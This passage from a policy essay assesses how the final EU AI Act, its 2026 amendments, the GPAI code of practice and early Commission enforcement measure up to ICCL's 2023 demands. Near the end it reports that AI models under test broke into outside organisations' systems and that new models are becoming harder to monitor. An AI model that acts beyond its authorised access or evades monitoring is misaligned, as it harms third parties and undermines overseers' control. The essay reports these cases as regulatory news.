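| Complaints and access to courts | Partly met | Articles 85, 89 and 110 |
| Remote and unannounced inspections | Met for systems | Articles 74(5) and 75a(4) |
| No self-classification of systems | Not met | Article 6(3) and (4) |

The adopted rules most clearly fall short of what Shrishak asked for on outside assessment. Article 55 requires evaluation, but the provider can do it alone. The Act's preamble mentions independent external testing only as an option. Article 43 also has providers check their own high-risk systems in sensitive areas such as hiring or policing, except that providers of biometric systems need an outside assessor if they have not fully applied official technical standards. Some products, such as medical devices, need an outside check under other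 EU laws. The Digital Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for some of these outside checks but did not extend them to more kinds of system.

ICCL wanted every AI system in a public database so that outsiders could examine how it was used and by whom. Article 49 requires registration of most high-risk systems, and public authorities must register their use of them. But systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see, although people have little chance to avoid the technology in these areas. The only models the Commission has to list publicly are those with systemic risk. A provider describes a model's intended tasks in its technical documentation, which it gives to authorities on request but does not have to publish.

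Article 73, on incident reporting, still refers to a causal link between the system and the harm. In the hospital case, where a patient dies after an AI system has ranked the emergency queue, the provider could still blame understaffing. But the provider now has a reporting deadline, which is 10 days after it learns of the incident if someone has died. Article 26 also requires the hospital to report any serious incident it identifies, so the authority can learn of the death from the hospital, which has less reason to protect the system's reputation.

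The Commission's 2021 draft covered near-misses by defining a serious incident to include one that "might have led" to serious harm, but the final definition covers only incidents that did lead to it. The corresponding reporting duty for models applies only to those in the upper tier. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance on reporting deals only with high-risk systems, so it does not explain that duty.

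Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not set the deadline for action that ICCL had wanted. The Digital Omnibus introduced a four-month deadline for the AI Office to answer requests, but only those from national authorities. Article 89 lets companies that build on a GPAI model complain to the AI Office about its provider, a right that members of the public do not have. Article 110 allows consumer organisations to bring collective actions, but the Act gives individuals no new right to sue a provider.

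ICCL got more of what it asked for on inspections. Article 74 lets national authorities use their powers of unannounced inspection and reverse engineering remotely. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office similar inspection powers over systems whose supplier also supplies the model, such as ChatGPT. The AI Office must inform the national authority before an inspection but does not have to warn the company.

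### Companies that classify their own systems

Many others shared Shrishak's complaint that companies could choose whether their systems were high-risk. In September 2023, 118 civil society organisations had already issued a joint statement, BEUC's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), objecting that a company could "unilaterally decide" whether the law applied to it.

The exemption survived in Article 6. The Act lists sensitive uses that normally make a system high-risk, but a provider can conclude that its system poses no significant risk. The system must meet one of four conditions:

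- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

Software that files job applications by vacancy might qualify for the exemption, but software that scores applicants on their personal data would not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk.

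The provider must document its reasoning before release, register the system and show the documentation to any authority that asks for it. Under Article 80, an authority can reclassify the system, and the provider faces a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. But the provider does not have to convince anyone before selling the product. The rule for large models is stricter, because a provider that disputes its place in the upper tier has to convince the Commission.

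In November 2025, the Commission proposed ending registration for these exempted systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that telecoms associations supported the change, while consumer groups, doctors and the EU's data protection authorities opposed it. The EU's Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, also argued that a provider's decision to exempt a system should not remain purely internal.

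The final Digital Omnibus kept registration but removed two items from the form: a short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk, and the list of member states where the system is available. The public will be able to see which of the four conditions the provider relies on, but not the provider's explanation. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but they will have less information to decide which ones to request.

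The reform also gave providers more say over whether AI in regulated products, such as lifts or toys, counts as a safety component, which can make it high-risk. Whether a component has a safety function now depends on its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider". Whatever the provider intended, a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health or safety.

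The high-risk rules, including Article 6, do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for regulated products. The duties for models, which France, Germany and Italy had tried to remove, kept their original dates and so took effect before the high-risk rules, which the three countries were willing to accept.

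### Shrishak on the final text

Like Shrishak, Hacker (2023) found fault with the December deal. *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* called it "extremely important" but criticised its treatment of foundation models and open-source AI.

In *Hope*, a May 2024 article on the environmental rules in the Act's final text, Warso and Shrishak (2024) called those rules "limited and inadequate". GPAI providers must document a model's energy consumption, but if they do not know it, they may estimate it from the computing resources used. The Commission may also consider the energy used in training when it assesses systemic risk. Warso and Shrishak did not say whether 10^25 operations was a sensible threshold, or whether the law should have tiers.

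They did restate the argument about incentives from the standoff. Without binding rules and oversight, they wrote, developers have too little reason to put environmental concerns ahead of short-term profits. They accepted that voluntary initiatives "can complement regulatory efforts" but not that they can replace legal obligations. This supports the view that Shrishak was consistent in recommending voluntary near-miss reports while opposing voluntary codes as a substitute for law. The final Act similarly combines legal obligations with voluntary measures. Article 55 states the largest developers' duties in a few broad sentences, and a voluntary code of practice supplies much of the detail.

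## Whether the code of practice and enforcement answer the objection

Shrishak asked in November 2023 why any company would follow a rule that carried no sanction. In the final Act, the voluntary code accompanies binding duties, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models for breaching those duties.

### A code attached to legal duties

Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, encourages and helps to draw up codes of practice. A code should cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and set specific objectives, and participants report regularly on their progress. As adopted in 2024, the article also let the Commission write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025, so developers could not escape the duties by delaying the drafting.

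The AI Office published the finished code on 10 July 2025. Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary compliance tool in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider, while the safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. Independent experts drafted the code over several months, amid what the law firm King & Spalding called "intense debates and lobbying from various sides". On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate.

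The safety chapter is much more specific than Article 55. A signatory must decide in advance how much risk it would accept, test its model against that level and send the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model. Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Risks to fundamental rights, Shrishak's main concern, are not among the four, although a signatory must consider whether its model poses them.

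Signing the code mainly makes it easier to prove compliance. According to ICAEW's *European Commission unveils AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promised signatories that it would focus on whether they followed the code, which makes enforcement more predictable. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* adds that signatories would have a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty than other providers. Under Article 101, the Commission must take a provider's commitments under a code into account when setting a fine. But following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the law.

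A company that does not sign the code has the same duties under the Act. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general-purpose AI code* explains that it must show how its other measures ensure compliance. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a company compare its measures with the code and explain the gaps. The Commission also warned that the company might receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office would know less about how the company complied.

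Under the Act, a developer can reject the code, but it then has to satisfy the regulator in some other way. This is the main difference from the joint paper, under which a developer that ignored the code would at first have risked only bad publicity.

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it had to show in other ways that it met the transparency and copyright duties. The other large American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, signed the whole code. So did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two start-ups that had lobbied against rules for models. These signatures do not show that the companies would have followed a code without legal duties behind it, since by then they had to comply with the law anyway.

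### Outside evaluators

Unlike the Act, the code also partly meets the demand for outside assessment of models. Its safety chapter requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to running its own tests.

A signatory can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. The second is when the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

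The second exception could matter a lot if few organisations have the skills and independence to do the evaluations. The AI Office held a workshop on what to require of evaluators, and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The signatory also chooses its own evaluator, and the evaluation covers systemic risks rather than every foreseeable use. External evaluation under the code is therefore more limited than the assessment Shrishak and Ryan proposed, and applies only to signatories in the upper tier.

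### The Commission's powers

The duties for GPAI models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission had to wait another year before it could enforce them. It now has four main powers:

- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a provider.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's information is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk.
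- Under Article 93, it can request corrective measures, and it can have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a provider that has broken none of the underlying duties. Refusing an information request is enough, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The same maximum fine applies to giving misleading answers and to refusing access for an evaluation. A provider with something to hide therefore gains little by staying silent. Under the joint paper, nobody could have compelled it to answer.

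Stan also reports that the Commission can evaluate models before their release. This power comes closer to an outside check than anything in the 2021 draft, but the Commission decides when to use it, and a provider can normally release a model without waiting for an evaluation.

The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the regulation that sets out the detailed procedure, which took effect slightly later, on 10 August 2026. The regulation covers how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and a provider's right to see the file and respond to preliminary findings before any fine.

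SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) notes that the rules become enforceable for existing models only in 2027. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This extension covers GPT-4 but not GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025.

### What a fine does to the incentive

An invented example shows how much difference a sanction makes. Suppose a provider has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion and would have to spend €20 million to comply with a duty. The maximum fine is 3% of its turnover, or €300 million. A provider that weighs only money compares the cost of complying with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Complying is cheaper if:

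chance of the fine × €300 million > €20 million

The chance therefore has to exceed 20/300, or about 6.7%. Without a sanction, the left-hand side is zero however likely the regulator is to discover the breach, so ignoring the duty always saves €20 million. The result depends heavily on the size of the fine, as these variations show:

| Case, with a compliance cost of €20 million | Fine | Chance needed for complying to be cheaper |
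|---|---|---|
| Turnover of €10 billion, maximum fine | €300 million | 6.7% |
| Turnover of €10 billion, a tenth of the maximum | €30 million | 66.7% |
| Turnover of €400 million, maximum fine | €15 million | No chance is high enough |
| No sanction | €0 | No chance is high enough |

Regulators often fine companies much less than the maximum, so 6.7% is the best case for the law. Complying would cost the smaller provider more than its maximum fine, so a fine alone would not persuade it to comply. However, few companies of that size are likely to be in the upper tier, where the expensive duties apply.

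The calculation also leaves out what a provider could gain by breaking the rules. If safety tests delay a release by three months and the delay costs €400 million in sales, even a €300 million fine that was certain to be imposed would cost less than waiting. When developers are racing each other, the lost time may well matter more than the cost of the tests.

Other omitted factors make compliance more attractive. A provider that pays a fine must still comply, so it may have to spend the €20 million anyway. The Commission could also restrict the model, and losing European customers could cost far more than €300 million. A breach may damage the provider's reputation, and many companies follow the law without calculating the odds of a fine.

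The chance of a fine is the hardest number to estimate, and a high maximum does not make up for weak enforcement. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, a higher share than the AI Act, but ICCL still found neglect among online advertisers. Fines answer Shrishak's question only if companies expect the Commission to impose them.

### The first four months

The AI Office has more staff than ICCL feared national authorities would get, but its job is also harder. Before its enforcement powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people. Pisonero Hernández said in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*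 (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure, 36, for the unit that would use the new powers.

Forty specialists may be enough to question a handful of developers, but probably not to repeat all their tests. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen announced a call to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate models, especially for cybersecurity, aiming to have it ready by 2027.

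The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler had found the AI Office "very cooperative" until then, but now it expected providers to have their documents ready and to have either signed the code or complied with its chapters another way. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the requests dealt with cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Virkkunen did not name the companies.

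The AI Office also opened channels for complaints from the public, for companies that build on GPAI models and for whistleblowers. These matter for the incentive because they can reveal a breach that the provider would rather not report.

The most serious case so far concerns incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems. The Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies by 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

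Benifei, who had co-led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from "a company blog post". 高 (2026), writing for the Chinese business news site Yicai in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. But Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, notes that OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the AI Office. Benifei's complaint may therefore be unfair to OpenAI, though the regulator still depended on the company to tell it. Herbosch argues that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones.

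In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). These requests are the clearest practical difference so far from the joint paper's approach, because with only a code, the AI Office would have had to rely on what the companies chose to provide.

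It is less clear whether the Act covers the incidents at all. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers told journalists that this exemption applied to the incidents. But according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, unnamed people familiar with the matter thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's preamble gives this reading some support, because it calls for providers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle. If the lawyers are right, however, a provider could avoid a fine under the Act for a serious incident that happened during testing.

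The Commission asked both companies for more information in November. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, it had not fined either company.

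Four months is too short to treat the lack of fines as a failure, since the Commission must hear a provider before penalising it. But critics already worry that the checks are too weak. Uuk describes an open letter by three organisations, including The Future Society, together with two members of Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell. They urged the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also argued that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify those declarations. Shrishak made much the same complaint about self-assessment in 2023.

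### Shrishak on enforcement

Shrishak turned to enforcement soon after the EU adopted the Act. In July 2024, he signed ICCL's *Submission to the Irish Government on AI Act Implementation* (2024), which dealt with the national authorities that supervise AI systems rather than with the AI Office. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and he wrote that the country was losing credibility as a regulator because of its "lethargic enforcement of the GDPR".

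He proposed that existing product regulators supervise AI in the products they already covered. A central authority, such as Ireland's Data Protection Commission, would handle banned systems and most high-risk uses. It would also employ technical experts whom other regulators could consult, and the government would set up a pool of independent experts without conflicts of interest. He did not want Ireland to move enforcement staff to its regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new AI under supervision.

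Shrishak also wanted regulators to have an "investigative and sceptical" culture, and warned that a soft-touch regulator would fail to protect people. Sanctions were now in the law, but he was concerned that regulators would lack the money, skills or will to use them. This adds a condition to the argument about incentives in his 2023 article.

Ireland followed part of this advice. It spread the work across 15 authorities, according to The Irish Times (2026), and created a national AI Office to coordinate them (The Irish Times, *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body*, 2026). Other countries were slow to set up enforcement. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact.

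The submission predates both the code of practice and the 2026 amendments, so it does not show what Shrishak thinks of either. His standard for national regulators can still serve as a test of the AI Office, although he did not apply it that way. The AI Office showed scepticism when it rejected the companies' voluntary documents as insufficient, but a harder test will be whether it checks the formal replies against the models themselves.
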